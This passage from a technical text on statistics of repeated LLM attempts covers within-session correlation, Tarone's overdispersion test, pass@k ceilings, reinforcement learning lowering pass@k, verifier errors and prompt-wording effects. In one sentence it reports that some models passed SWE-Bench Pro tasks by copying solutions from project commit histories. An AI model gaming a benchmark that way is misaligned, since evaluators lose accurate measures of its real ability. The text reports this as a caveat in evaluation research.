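If the groups differ in size, n becomes n_j in the sums, and the n in the last line becomes a number slightly below the average group size. John and colleagues studied medical trials in which each patient receives two treatments many times, so their groups are patients. For language models, the formula gives the pooled rho if the groups are problems and rho_w if they are sessions at one problem.

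Suppose that a researcher runs five sessions of 20 attempts at one problem:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 20 attempts | 2 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 30 |

The squared counts sum to 226, which divided by 20 gives 11.3. The between-session mean square is (11.3 - 9)/4 = 0.575, and the within-session mean square is (30 - 11.3)/95 = 0.197. The estimate of rho_w is 0.378/4.315 = 0.088.

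*Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate* (Young-Xu and Chan, 2008) describes a simpler moment estimator for pooling event rates from several medical studies. On the same counts, it gives 0.063. It divides the spread between sessions by the number of sessions, while the analysis of variance divides by one fewer. The choice hardly matters with 500 groups, but with five it changes the estimate by almost a third.

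### A test for one problem

Counts as uneven as 2 and 10 could still be luck. Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived a test for this question, with a study of birth defects in animal litters as the example. Littermates share a mother as attempts share a session. The test needs only the counts and the overall success share p̂:

S = Σ (X_j - n_j p̂)² / (p̂(1 - p̂))

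Z = (S - N) / √(2 Σ n_j(n_j - 1))

If all sessions have the same rate, each term of S averages about n_j, so S should be close to N. With many sessions, Z then follows a standard normal distribution, and a large positive value indicates overdispersion.

In the example, p̂ = 0.3, so each session should have about 6 successes. The squared deviations from 6 add up to 46, so S = 46/0.21 = 219. The denominator is √3,800 = 61.6, and Z = (219 − 100)/61.6 = 1.93. If the attempts were independent, the probability of a Z at least this high would be 0.027.

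O'Neill's (2020) R function in *R/Tarone.R* labels the alternative hypothesis "greater" but returns a two-sided p-value, which here would be 0.054. The one-sided p-value, which tests only for extra variation, is half that and falls below the customary 0.05 threshold.

Five sessions are also few for a normal approximation. When sessions are equal in size, an analyst can instead use the older binomial variance test, which is closely related to Tarone's statistic. The analyst divides S by n, which gives 10.95, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with J - 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. The probability is again 0.027, so the normal approximation is adequate in this case.

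An analyst could also fit a binomial and a beta-binomial distribution and compare their likelihoods. Young-Xu and Chan advise caution because the binomial corresponds to a correlation of zero, the edge of the range that the beta-binomial allows. The standard reference distribution for the likelihood ratio doesn't hold there. Tarone's statistic avoids the problem because it uses only the binomial fit.

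The test has little power against small correlations. The expected value of Z is roughly rho_w × √(J n(n - 1)/2). With five sessions of 256 attempts and a rho_w of 0.0007, this is 0.28, far too small to detect on one problem. Reaching an expected Z of 2 would take about 1,800 attempts in each of the five sessions. An analyst can measure small values of rho_w only by combining many problems.

### When the estimates mislead

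Problems that a model always or never solves carry no information about rho_w. Every session has the same count and p̂(1 - p̂) is zero, so both the estimator and Tarone's Z reduce to zero divided by zero. O'Neill's function returns Z = 0 if every attempt succeeded and an undefined value if every attempt failed. Replacing undefined values with zero would count missing data as evidence for independence. The extended quasi-likelihood estimator, also in John and colleagues' list, cannot be computed directly if any session has a count of 0 or n, because its formula takes logarithms of the counts. John and colleagues add 10^-8 to such counts so that it can be computed.

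When the groups are whole problems, those the model always or never solves affect the estimate. Bay and Yearick warn that the formula can return a small or negative value on benchmarks with many such problems, and they advise setting negative values to zero. This happens when the model solves nearly everything and its few failures are scattered. If a benchmark instead consists of problems the model always solves and problems it never solves, the within-problem mean square is zero and the estimate is 1.

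Negative estimates can also arise by chance. If each of the five sessions in the example had produced 6 successes, the estimate would be -1/19, or -0.053, although the true rho_w can't be below zero under de Finetti's theorem. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* reports that the analysis-of-variance estimator is slightly too low on average.

A significant result doesn't show what caused it. A changed prompt template, a model update and a faulty grader that affects one session's outputs can all produce the same uneven counts. Running Tarone's test on a whole benchmark with problems as the groups will almost always give a very large Z, because problems differ in difficulty.

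### Five sessions on MATH-500

The logs that Brown and colleagues released can't be used to test for session effects, because Bay and Yearick treat those attempts as independent by construction and use them only for rho_b. For rho_w, they use a log that Beeching, Tunstall and Rush published through Hugging Face in 2024. It contains the complete outputs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the MATH-500 problems, sampled at temperature 0.8 without nucleus truncation. The model made 256 attempts at every problem in each of five sessions, for 640,000 attempts in total.

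Bay and Yearick graded every output with math-verify, the program used to label the dataset, and reproduced the published single-attempt accuracy of about 0.27 to within roughly one percentage point. For each problem, they measured how much the success rate varied across the five sessions and subtracted the variation expected from a binomial count of 256 attempts. This gave a rho_w of 0.0007, with a 95% interval from 0.0005 to 0.0009.

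On a problem with a success rate of 0.27, chance alone gives the share of successes in a session of 256 attempts a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A rho_w of 0.0007 means that the underlying rate also varies between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. This makes the variance of the counts 18% larger than binomial, so the 256 attempts estimate the problem's success rate about as precisely as 217 independent ones would. By comparison, differences in difficulty between problems gave a rho_b of 0.402 on the same log.

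The interval excludes zero, so sampling noise alone does not explain the estimate. But the estimate is what remains after subtracting a binomial term more than five times as large, so small choices in the calculation matter. For example, setting negative estimates to zero is harmless for one pooled estimate, but it biases the average of 500 per-problem estimates upward. With five sessions of 256 fully independent attempts per problem, that bias alone would produce an apparent rho_w of about 0.001. The log is therefore evidence that rho_w is at most about 0.001, and it's hard to say whether the true value differs from zero.

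Bay and Yearick also check the two-level identity on this log. The directly pooled correlation is 0.401, and rho_b + (1 - rho_b) rho_w is 0.402. This agreement is weak evidence about rho_w because the rho_w term adds only 0.0004 to the sum, less than the difference between the two figures.

### Identical wrong answers

The model's answers repeated far more than one might expect from such a small rho_w. Bay and Yearick computed an effective number of distinct answers for each problem, 1/Σ p_a², where p_a is the share of attempts that gave answer a. The sum is the probability that two attempts give the same answer, and if m answers were equally common, the formula would return m. With 256 attempts per problem, the median over the 500 problems was about 13.

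Independent attempts can repeat the same wrong answer many times, as long as its probability stays constant across attempts. An answer with probability 0.25 will appear about 64 times in 256 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 7. If it appeared 30 times in one session of 256 attempts and 110 times in another, that would be evidence that its probability changed between sessions, and so evidence against independence. An analyst can run Tarone's test on the count of any particular answer, just as on the count of correct answers.

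The 13 effective answers matter for a system that has no verifier and returns its most common answer. They don't affect pass@k, which depends only on the success rate, and they are also not an effective sample size in the sense of the design effect. On this log, at least one of 256 attempts was right for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only 45%, and that figure changed little after about 64 attempts.

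### One small model and many hosted ones

The MATH-500 result comes from a preprint and covers one small model, one benchmark and one decoding configuration. Its five sessions used different random seeds but the same model and temperature. Nothing changed that could plausibly have affected the success rate, so the argument from fresh random numbers predicts a near-zero rho_w. The test confirms that argument for one software set-up, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a provider updates its servers between sessions. For later work, Bay and Yearick propose a study with at least 200 problems, at least 256 attempts per problem, and a range of temperatures, truncation levels and prompts.

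Some recent measurements suggest that hosted models vary from day to day. *GardenBench* (2026) runs the same tasks on many models every day. Between August 17 and 31, 2026, the accuracy of DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro fluctuated most, while Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed fairly steady. But sampling alone produces some fluctuation. With one attempt at each of 100 fixed tasks, an average success rate of 0.7 and a rho_b of 0.5, the daily score moves by about 3 points even if the model doesn't change.

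*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (2026) followed one model on one physics task, averaging ten answers at each time point. The average score showed no overall drift, but time-of-day patterns seemed to differ between days of the week. If those patterns are real, the hidden rate θ depends on the hour a session runs.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran the same GPT-4.1 set-up on five days, including a weekend, and found fairly stable average results. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the paper considers normal fluctuation given the failure rates in its other experiments.

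Estimating rho_w for a hosted model would require several attempts per problem in each session and a comparison with binomial noise. A service change that shifted accuracy on all problems in the same direction would be easier to detect in benchmark totals than in single problems. On a log the size of MATH-500, a session's total accuracy varies by only about 0.1 points from sampling, so even a half-point shift across all problems would stand out.

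### Why a tiny correlation can matter for rare successes

A rho_w of 0.0007 is negligible on problems with moderate success rates. On problems where success is rare, the same correlation implies a much larger relative change in the rate. The variance of θ is rho_w × p(1 - p), and dividing by p² gives the squared relative spread:

Var(θ)/p² = rho_w (1 - p)/p

The standard deviation of the session rate is under 3% of its average for p = 0.5 and 84% for p = 0.001. The table below shows the effect on pass@k if θ follows a beta distribution and the whole large run takes place in one session. In each row k is 10/p, so the expected number of successes is always ten.

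| p | Standard deviation of θ, relative to p | k | pass@k, independent attempts | pass@k, beta model with rho_w = 0.0007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 100 | 0.99997 | 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.9995 |
| 0.001 | 84% | 10,000 | 0.99995 | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 265% | 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.46 |

For p = 0.001, the beta distribution has α = 1.43 and β = 1,426, and the miss rate after 10,000 attempts is about 5%, against 0.005% under independence. Most misses come from sessions with very low θ. In about one session in twenty, θ is less than a tenth of its average, so 10,000 attempts yield less than one success on average. Pass@10,000 falls from 0.97 to 0.92 as rho_w rises across its reported interval, from 0.0005 to 0.0009. Like differences in difficulty, variation in θ between sessions makes a forecast that assumes independent attempts too high.

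The calculation applies a pooled rho_w to rare-success problems, which the MATH-500 data can't justify. The pooled value mostly reflects problems with moderate success rates. A problem with p = 0.001 would produce one or two successes in all 1,280 attempts, too few to show whether its rate changes between sessions.

The pooled figure fits equally well if a session multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 - p), by a similar factor on every problem, and under that assumption the effect disappears. The factor would typically be within about 6% of 1 to produce a pooled rho_w of 0.0007 on MATH-500. On a problem with p = 0.001, the success rate would then vary by about 6% instead of 84%, and pass@10,000 would stay above 0.9999.

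Long sessions on a hard problem would distinguish the two assumptions. With p = 0.001 and 10,000 attempts per session, both predict an average of ten successes per session. The standard deviation of that count is 8.9 if rho_w is 0.0007, but 3.2 if the odds vary by only 6% between sessions, which is almost the same as for independent attempts.

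## Systematic errors that more attempts do not remove

A small pilot usually can't distinguish a problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts from one it never solves, but at large k the forecast depends on how many of each the benchmark contains.

A success rate p of exactly zero is rarer than it seems. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, so p is above zero if any text within the length limit would satisfy the verifier. As Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, though not within any realistic budget. The rate is exactly zero if the answer doesn't fit in the token limit, if the verifier rejects every correct answer, or if truncated sampling (covered in a later section) removes a token that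 the answer needs.

In a forecast, a tiny per-attempt success rate p has nearly the same effect as a rate of zero. When k × p is far below 1, the chance of solving the problem in k attempts is about k × p, so a rate of one in ten million gives a chance of about 0.001 in 10,000 attempts. Which problems count as never solved therefore depends on the settings and on the size of the large run.

### The ceiling at 1 - pi_0

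Let pi_0 be the share of problems with a success rate of zero. The remaining problems have positive rates, and M_k is the average of (1 - p)^k over them. Then

pass@k = (1 - pi_0)(1 - M_k)

As k grows, (1 - p)^k approaches zero for every positive p, so M_k also approaches zero and pass@k levels off at 1 - pi_0. Bay and Yearick prove this limit for any distribution of success rates, assuming an accurate verifier.

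Suppose a benchmark has pi_0 = 0.1, and the success rates on the other 90% of problems follow a beta distribution with α = 1 and β = 4. That distribution has a mean of 0.2 and a miss rate of M_k = 4/(4 + k). The benchmark's average success rate is s = 0.18, and its intraclass correlation is 0.187. A forecaster who knows both values exactly but leaves out pi_0 would fit a single beta distribution with α = 0.78 and β = 3.57.

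| k | True pass@k | Beta-binomial without pi_0 | Plug-in formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The beta-binomial forecast is excellent up to k = 10 but about nine points too high at k = 1,000, and a pilot would give little warning of this error. With ten attempts at each of 100 problems, the true benchmark leaves 35.7 problems unsolved on average, and the fitted distribution predicts 34.6. The random choice of problems alone moves that count by about 4.8. The rest of the histogram is nearly as close, and reliably telling the two distributions apart from ten attempts per problem would require well over a thousand problems. Of the 35.7 unsolved problems, ten are impossible and the others are only hard, but the pilot can't distinguish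 between them.

More attempts per problem narrow the range but do not eliminate it. Suppose the tenth of problems treated as impossible had a success rate of one in 100,000 instead of zero. Pass@10,000 would be 0.91, almost the same as before, but pass@1,000,000 would be 1.00. A curve that has gone flat may therefore rise again with more attempts.

Any forecast that leaves out pi_0 approaches 1 as k grows, so it will eventually be too high if pi_0 is positive. It can still be too low at smaller k, as the beta-binomial forecast for the 8B model on MATH was at k = 10,000.

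### Missing knowledge and repeated misreadings

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe an attempt as picking a strategy and then carrying it out, which helps to explain very low success rates. A problem's success rate is the sum, over the valid strategies, of the probability that the model picks the strategy times the probability that it reaches a correct answer with it. This sum is close to zero if the model almost never picks a valid strategy or can't complete the valid ones it picks.

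Missing knowledge works through the second factor, and its effect depends on the answer format. If the answer is an obscure name, the model has little chance of guessing it. If the question has four options, a uniform guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and 16 guesses succeed at least once with probability 0.99. The 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond have four options each. Cheng and colleagues made 1,024 attempts at every question with Qwen3-14B-Base, and the pass rate rose from 36.7% with one attempt to 100%. Guessing alone could produce that 100%, so it is little evidence of what the model knows.

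After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the same model reached only 97.5% on GPQA-Diamond, or 193 of its 198 questions. Missing knowledge can't explain the other five, since a model that guessed would have chosen the right option hundreds of times. Either the trained model put nearly all its probability on wrong options, or its answers failed for a reason unrelated to the question, such as running out of tokens.

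A misreading lowers the first factor. Suppose a question has two possible readings, and the model adopts the intended one once in 10,000 attempts and then always answers correctly. Its success rate is 0.0001 even though it has all the knowledge it needs. The attempts remain independent, as they did on MATH-500, where the most common answer was wrong on more than half of the problems. Each new attempt at the same wording has only a 0.0001 chance of success, but a different wording may raise that chance a great deal, as the next section describes.

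### How reinforcement learning can lower pass@k

Training can push success rates towards zero. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at each training problem, a verifier grades them, and training raises the probability of outputs like the correct ones. Because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1, making some solutions more likely reduces the total probability of all others.

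A benchmark of two problems shows the consequence. Suppose the base model's success rates per attempt are 0.3 and 0.01, and training changes them to 0.8 and 0.0001. Pass@1 rises from 0.155 to 0.40. But by the eighth attempt the base model is ahead, and its pass@100 is 0.82, compared with 0.50 for the trained model.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models, mainly Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. They sampled both at temperature 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, usually made 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, and computed pass@k with the combinatorial estimator. The trained models had higher pass@k at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points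 ahead at k = 128. The curves for code and visual reasoning were similar.

The distribution of success rates changed as the two-problem example suggests. On Minerva, the trained 7B model had more problems with accuracies near 1 and fewer with low accuracies such as 0.1 or 0.2, but it also had more that it never solved in 128 attempts. Zero successes in 128 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.02. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

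Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, which allows a cleaner check. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others and on MATH500. These are the percentages for GRPO, one of six training algorithms they compared:

| | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
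| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 training steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

These numbers only partly support the claim in the paper's summary that base models overtake trained ones on all benchmarks as k increases. After 150 steps, the models trained with all six algorithms were still ahead of the base model on MATH500 at k = 256. On Omni-MATH, three of the six also finished above the base model, two by 0.1 points (one problem in 821) and the third by 0.6 points. The loss became clear with longer training. By 450 steps, pass@256 on Omni-MATH had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, while pass@1 kept rising. On MATH500, the final difference was four problems.

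Less varied output explains part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the whole pass@k curve.

### Replies and newer results

Whether training raises or lowers pass@k at large k depends on the model, the task and the training data. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that on AIME the pass@k curves of a 7B model and its trained version crossed at k = 64, while the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On synthetic logic puzzles, training raised pass@k for both sizes.

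The October 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues go further, to 1,024 independent attempts per problem. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics alone and on a mixture of mathematics and code, with these results in percent:

| Benchmark | Base, k = 1 | Base, k = 1,024 | Math training, k = 1 | Math training, k = 1,024 | Math and code, k = 1 | Math and code, k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
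| MATH500 | 73.0 | 97.8 | 87.1 | 96.6 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 90.0 | 33.5 | 83.3 | 44.4 | 86.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 76.7 | 24.0 | 83.3 | 31.2 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 | 63.1 | 25.8 | 63.7 | 31.6 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 34.0 | 9.9 | 51.0 | 11.2 | 67.0 |

The paper makes 18 comparisons, including some on GPQA-Diamond and some with a second model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. Training raised pass@1 in 15 of them and lowered pass@1,024 in 11. The results on the two AIME editions go in opposite directions, but each edition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.7 points is two problems. The gains are much larger on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solves. On MATH500, the base model left 11 problems unsolved, while the trained models left 17 and 21. When k went from 256 to 1,024, the base model solved about nine more of these problems, and the model with mixed training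 solved only about two more.

Cheng and colleagues prove within their two-stage model that training can cause either change without creating any new strategy. Training favors the strategies that work on the training problems. If none of these works on a test problem, the success rate on that problem falls to zero in the limit they analyze, which adds to pi_0. If a favored strategy does work on a problem where the base model rarely picked it, the success rate rises and pass@k goes up. In both cases, the problems that matter at a given k have success rates near 1/k. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including a fixed list of strategies and, for the pass@k results, the assumption that a valid strategy always produces a right answer.

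Their analysis of actual solutions gives some support for this. For each of 240 questions, a language model grouped 16 solutions from the base model and 16 from the trained model by method. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 for the base model to 2.66 for the trained model. But 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a method absent from the base model's 16. That is weak evidence of new abilities, since a method the base model uses with probability 0.05 would be absent from 16 attempts about 44% of the time.

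Some claims on this question are weaker than they look because they come from small benchmarks. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning doesn't expand what a model can solve, based on one Qwen3-14B comparison in which pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the conclusion may rest on a difference of one problem.

Evidence that trained models stay ahead of their base models often stops at small k. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent whose best score in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), training applied directly to an unfinished base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. Neither result rules out the base model overtaking the trained model at k in the hundreds.

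Changes to the training method can avoid at least some of the loss. *CurveRL* (2026) gives more weight to hard problems. Its models stayed above the base model in 9 of 10 comparisons that ran to k = 512 or 1,024, while two standard methods lost ground to varying degrees. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a planned sequence of problems often raised pass@k at both small and large k, while ordinary training gave less consistent results at k = 256. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) replaced reinforcement learning with evolution strategies, which try random changes to a model's weights and move towards those that score well. On GSM8K, the base model overtook the reinforcement-learned versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct but not the evolved ones.

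Most of these results are consistent with ordinary reinforcement learning often lowering pass@k at large k by a few points on mathematics and raising it on tasks where the base model rarely succeeds. An estimate of pi_0, or of the distribution near zero, made on a base model therefore does not carry over to its trained version. A higher pass@1 in the pilot also does not guarantee a higher pass@1,000.

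### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

If a verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem, any model's success rate on that problem is zero. Brown and colleagues found one such case, a GSM8K problem with a wrong answer key. Software benchmarks can have many more, because their tests come from real projects and may check for details that the task description omits.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in a set of real software bugs. According to Moen (2026), these were the problems OpenAI's o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. Of the 138, 59.4% had serious defects in the tests or the problem description. Some tests required a particular function name that the description left out, and others checked features that the description did not specify.

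That makes 82 defective problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no solution could pass any of them, pass@k would level off at 0.836 or lower. This is the worst case, because a correct solution can still pass an overly strict test by happening to use the expected name. A model trained on the original fix can also reproduce the name, and OpenAI found signs of such exposure in all the leading models it checked. The same defective test can therefore produce a zero pass rate for one model and a high pass rate for another. The audit covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the other 362.

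OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and found that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* lists tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. Yet OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the broken tasks were impossible, no model could exceed about 70%. The best model must therefore have passed at least a third of them. Some of those passes may not reflect skill, since The Decoder also reports that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

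The share of broken tasks is therefore a poor estimate of pi_0 for forecasts. A better check is to read the problems that stayed unsolved in the pilot and determine whether a correct solution to each would pass.

### Wrong answers that the verifier accepts

False passes have the opposite effect, and they grow with k. Let f be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong attempt, and r the probability that it rejects a right one. The success rate that an evaluator measures is

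p(1 - r) + (1 - p) f

If a grader wrongly passes a fraction f of incorrect attempts, an unsolvable problem has a measured pass rate of f per attempt. With f = 0.001 and independent errors, the problem appears solved after 1,000 attempts with probability 1 - 0.999^1000 = 0.63. In the example where a fraction pi_0 = 0.1 of problems is unsolvable, the measured pass@1,000 would be 0.96 instead of 0.90, and the measured pass@10,000 would be 1.00, so the ceiling at 0.90 would disappear. The pilot is too small a check to reveal this error, because false passes raise the measured single-attempt pass rate s only from 0.180 to 0.181.

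The figure of 0.63 holds only if every unsolvable problem has the same false pass rate. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts a common wrong answer on 1% of unsolvable problems, with f = 0.1 on those and f = 0 on the others. The average is still 0.001, but only 1% of the unsolvable problems appear solved. Unequal rates lower the number of false solves for the same reason that unequal difficulty lowers pass@k, so 0.63 is the highest value that an average rate of 0.001 can produce. A forecaster therefore needs to know how false pass rates vary across problems as well as their average.

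Mathematics benchmarks that check only the final answer allow lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly has a success rate of 0.001 and would solve 64% of the problems with 1,024 attempts at each. Real models don't guess uniformly, but the risk is large enough that Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems with measured success rates above zero and below 5%, looking for at least one solution with sound reasoning to each.

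On GSM8K, the base model had a sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems examined, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, Yue and colleagues first removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for five of six, excluding one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses therefore can't account for most of the base model's successes, but one or two false solves in six would matter on a benchmark of 30 problems. Yue and colleagues regard code as safe from this problem because a guess almost never passes every unit test, but a program with a real bug can still pass if no test exercises the bug.

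### Ten ratings from one judge model

Where no test suite or answer key exists, a second model often acts as verifier. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested how much asking the verifier several times and taking the majority verdict reduces its errors. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether a response agreed with a reference answer, for 150 items from VerifyBench and 100 from a harder set. Each model rated each item ten times at temperature 0.7 under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 ratings. Human annotators supplied the true labels.

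On VerifyBench, ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the most correlated ratings under the standard prompt, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123, and no number of ratings would raise it above 1.130. This limit was somewhat higher on the harder set, but it never exceeded 3.13 in any of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and set. Larger judges' ratings were not consistently less correlated than those of smaller judges.

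Correlation between ratings can remove most of the benefit of a majority vote. Suppose a judge accepts wrong outputs 15% of the time, the rate used in the paper's simulations, and an output passes if at least six of ten ratings accept it. If the ratings were independent, a wrong output would pass with probability 0.0014. With a correlation of 0.75 and beta-distributed acceptance rates, the probability is 0.14, barely below the 0.15 for a single rating. This happens because most wrong outputs get ten rejections or nearly so, and a few get ten acceptances.

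How much false passes inflate pass@k depends on whether a judge that accepts one wrong attempt at a problem tends to accept the next one too. If the judge's errors are independent across attempts, a false pass rate of 0.14 gives an unsolvable problem a 0.99 probability of appearing solved within 32 attempts. If the judge instead makes the same mistake on every attempt at a problem, that probability stays at 0.14. The VerifyBench experiment can't distinguish these cases because it used at most one response per question.

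## Prompt wording as a condition that attempts share

A model that nearly always misreads a question may read a rephrased version correctly. Its success rate therefore depends on the wording as well as the problem, and pass@k depends on how a run divides its attempts among wordings. Most benchmark runs use the same prompt for every attempt at a problem, so the wording is a condition that all the attempts share.

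### Three ways to spread attempts over wordings

For a given problem, p_c is the success rate under wording c. The researcher draws wordings at random from a large collection, such as all the paraphrases a second model might write. E is the average over this collection, and p̄ = E[p_c]. Once the wording is fixed, the attempts are independent.

If the researcher draws one wording and keeps it, all k attempts fail with probability (1 - p_c)^k. Averaged over the possible draws, the miss rate is

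E[(1 - p_c)^k]

The researcher could instead draw m wordings and make r attempts with each, so that k = m × r. All r attempts with one wording fail with probability E[(1 - p_c)^r]. The m draws are independent, so these probabilities multiply:

(E[(1 - p_c)^r])^m

With a new wording for every attempt, r is 1 and m is k. The average of 1 - p_c is 1 - p̄, so the miss rate is

(1 - p̄)^k

Drawing a fresh random wording for each attempt adds no correlation, because each attempt succeeds with probability p̄, the average success rate across wordings, whatever happened on the others. Pass@k then follows the binomial formula for a constant success rate of p̄.

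The miss rate is always highest with one wording and lowest with a new wording each time. The proof uses Jensen's inequality twice, in the form E[X^m] ≥ (E[X])^m for any quantity X that is never negative. Setting X = (1 - p_c)^r gives

E[(1 - p_c)^k] ≥ (E[(1 - p_c)^r])^m

Setting X = 1 - p_c, with r as the exponent, gives E[(1 - p_c)^r] ≥ (1 - p̄)^r. Raising both sides to the power m gives

(E[(1 - p_c)^r])^m ≥ (1 - p̄)^k

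If m and r are both above 1, the three miss rates are equal only when every wording has the same success rate. The order also holds for a whole benchmark, since it holds for each problem and averaging preserves it.

For a fixed k, using more wordings with fewer attempts on each never raises the miss rate. With r attempts per wording, the k-th root of the miss rate is (E[(1 - p_c)^r])^(1/r). This is the power mean of the failure rates with exponent r, and it never decreases as r grows.

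### A problem that half the wordings hide

Suppose the success rate is 0 under half the wordings and 0.02 under the other half, so p̄ = 0.01. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

| Attempts k | One wording throughout | Ten wordings, k/10 attempts each | New wording each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.434 | 0.617 | 0.634 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.997 | 0.99996 |

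The expected number of successes is the same across each row, for example ten at k = 1,000. With one wording, half of the runs have a good wording and get about twenty successes, and the other half have a bad wording and get none. With ten wordings, the chance that all of them are bad is 1 in 1,024. The rest of the 0.3% miss rate comes from runs with only a few good wordings, where all 100 attempts with each good wording fail.

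At k = 10, the choice of plan hardly matters because the model will probably fail under all three, with a chance of success close to k × p̄. The chances of success differ more between plans once a good wording is likely to produce a success, which here takes about 1/0.02 = 50 attempts.

In this example, the correlation between two attempts with the same wording is Var(p_c)/(p̄(1 - p̄)) = 0.0001/0.0099, or about 0.01. This is the formula for rho_w with wordings in place of sessions. As with sessions, a correlation this small would be negligible on a problem of moderate difficulty but can matter a great deal when successes are rare.

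A few extra wordings recover most of the loss. At k = 1,000, two wordings raise the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.75, and five raise it to 0.97. A run needs more wordings if good ones are rarer. If only a tenth of the wordings work, each with a success rate of 0.1, p̄ is still 0.01, but ten wordings with 100 attempts each succeed 65% of the time, while a hundred wordings with ten attempts each succeed 99.9% of the time. If a share d of the wordings has a success rate of zero, a run with m wordings has at most a 1 - d^m chance of success, however many attempts it makes.

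### When variation raises pass@k

When the success rate varies with prompt wording, using one randomly chosen wording for all k attempts gives a lower expected pass@k than a constant success rate of p̄, the average over wordings. Drawing a new wording at random for each attempt gives the same expected pass@k as the constant rate. Planning the attempts so that each wording is used equally often gives a higher one.

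Suppose that a researcher has a fixed list of k wordings with success rates p_1 to p_k and uses each one once. The miss rate is the product of the failure rates, (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_k). By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of k non-negative numbers is at most the k-th power of their average, so

(1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)...(1 - p_k) ≤ (1 - p̄)^k

where p̄ is now the average over the list. The two sides are equal only if all the rates are the same.

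High success rates make the difference easy to see. Suppose there are two wordings, one with a rate of 0 and the other with a rate of 0.8, and the researcher makes four attempts:

| Plan | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Pick one wording at random and keep it | 0.50 |
| Pick a wording at random for each attempt | 0.87 |
| Use each wording twice | 0.96 |

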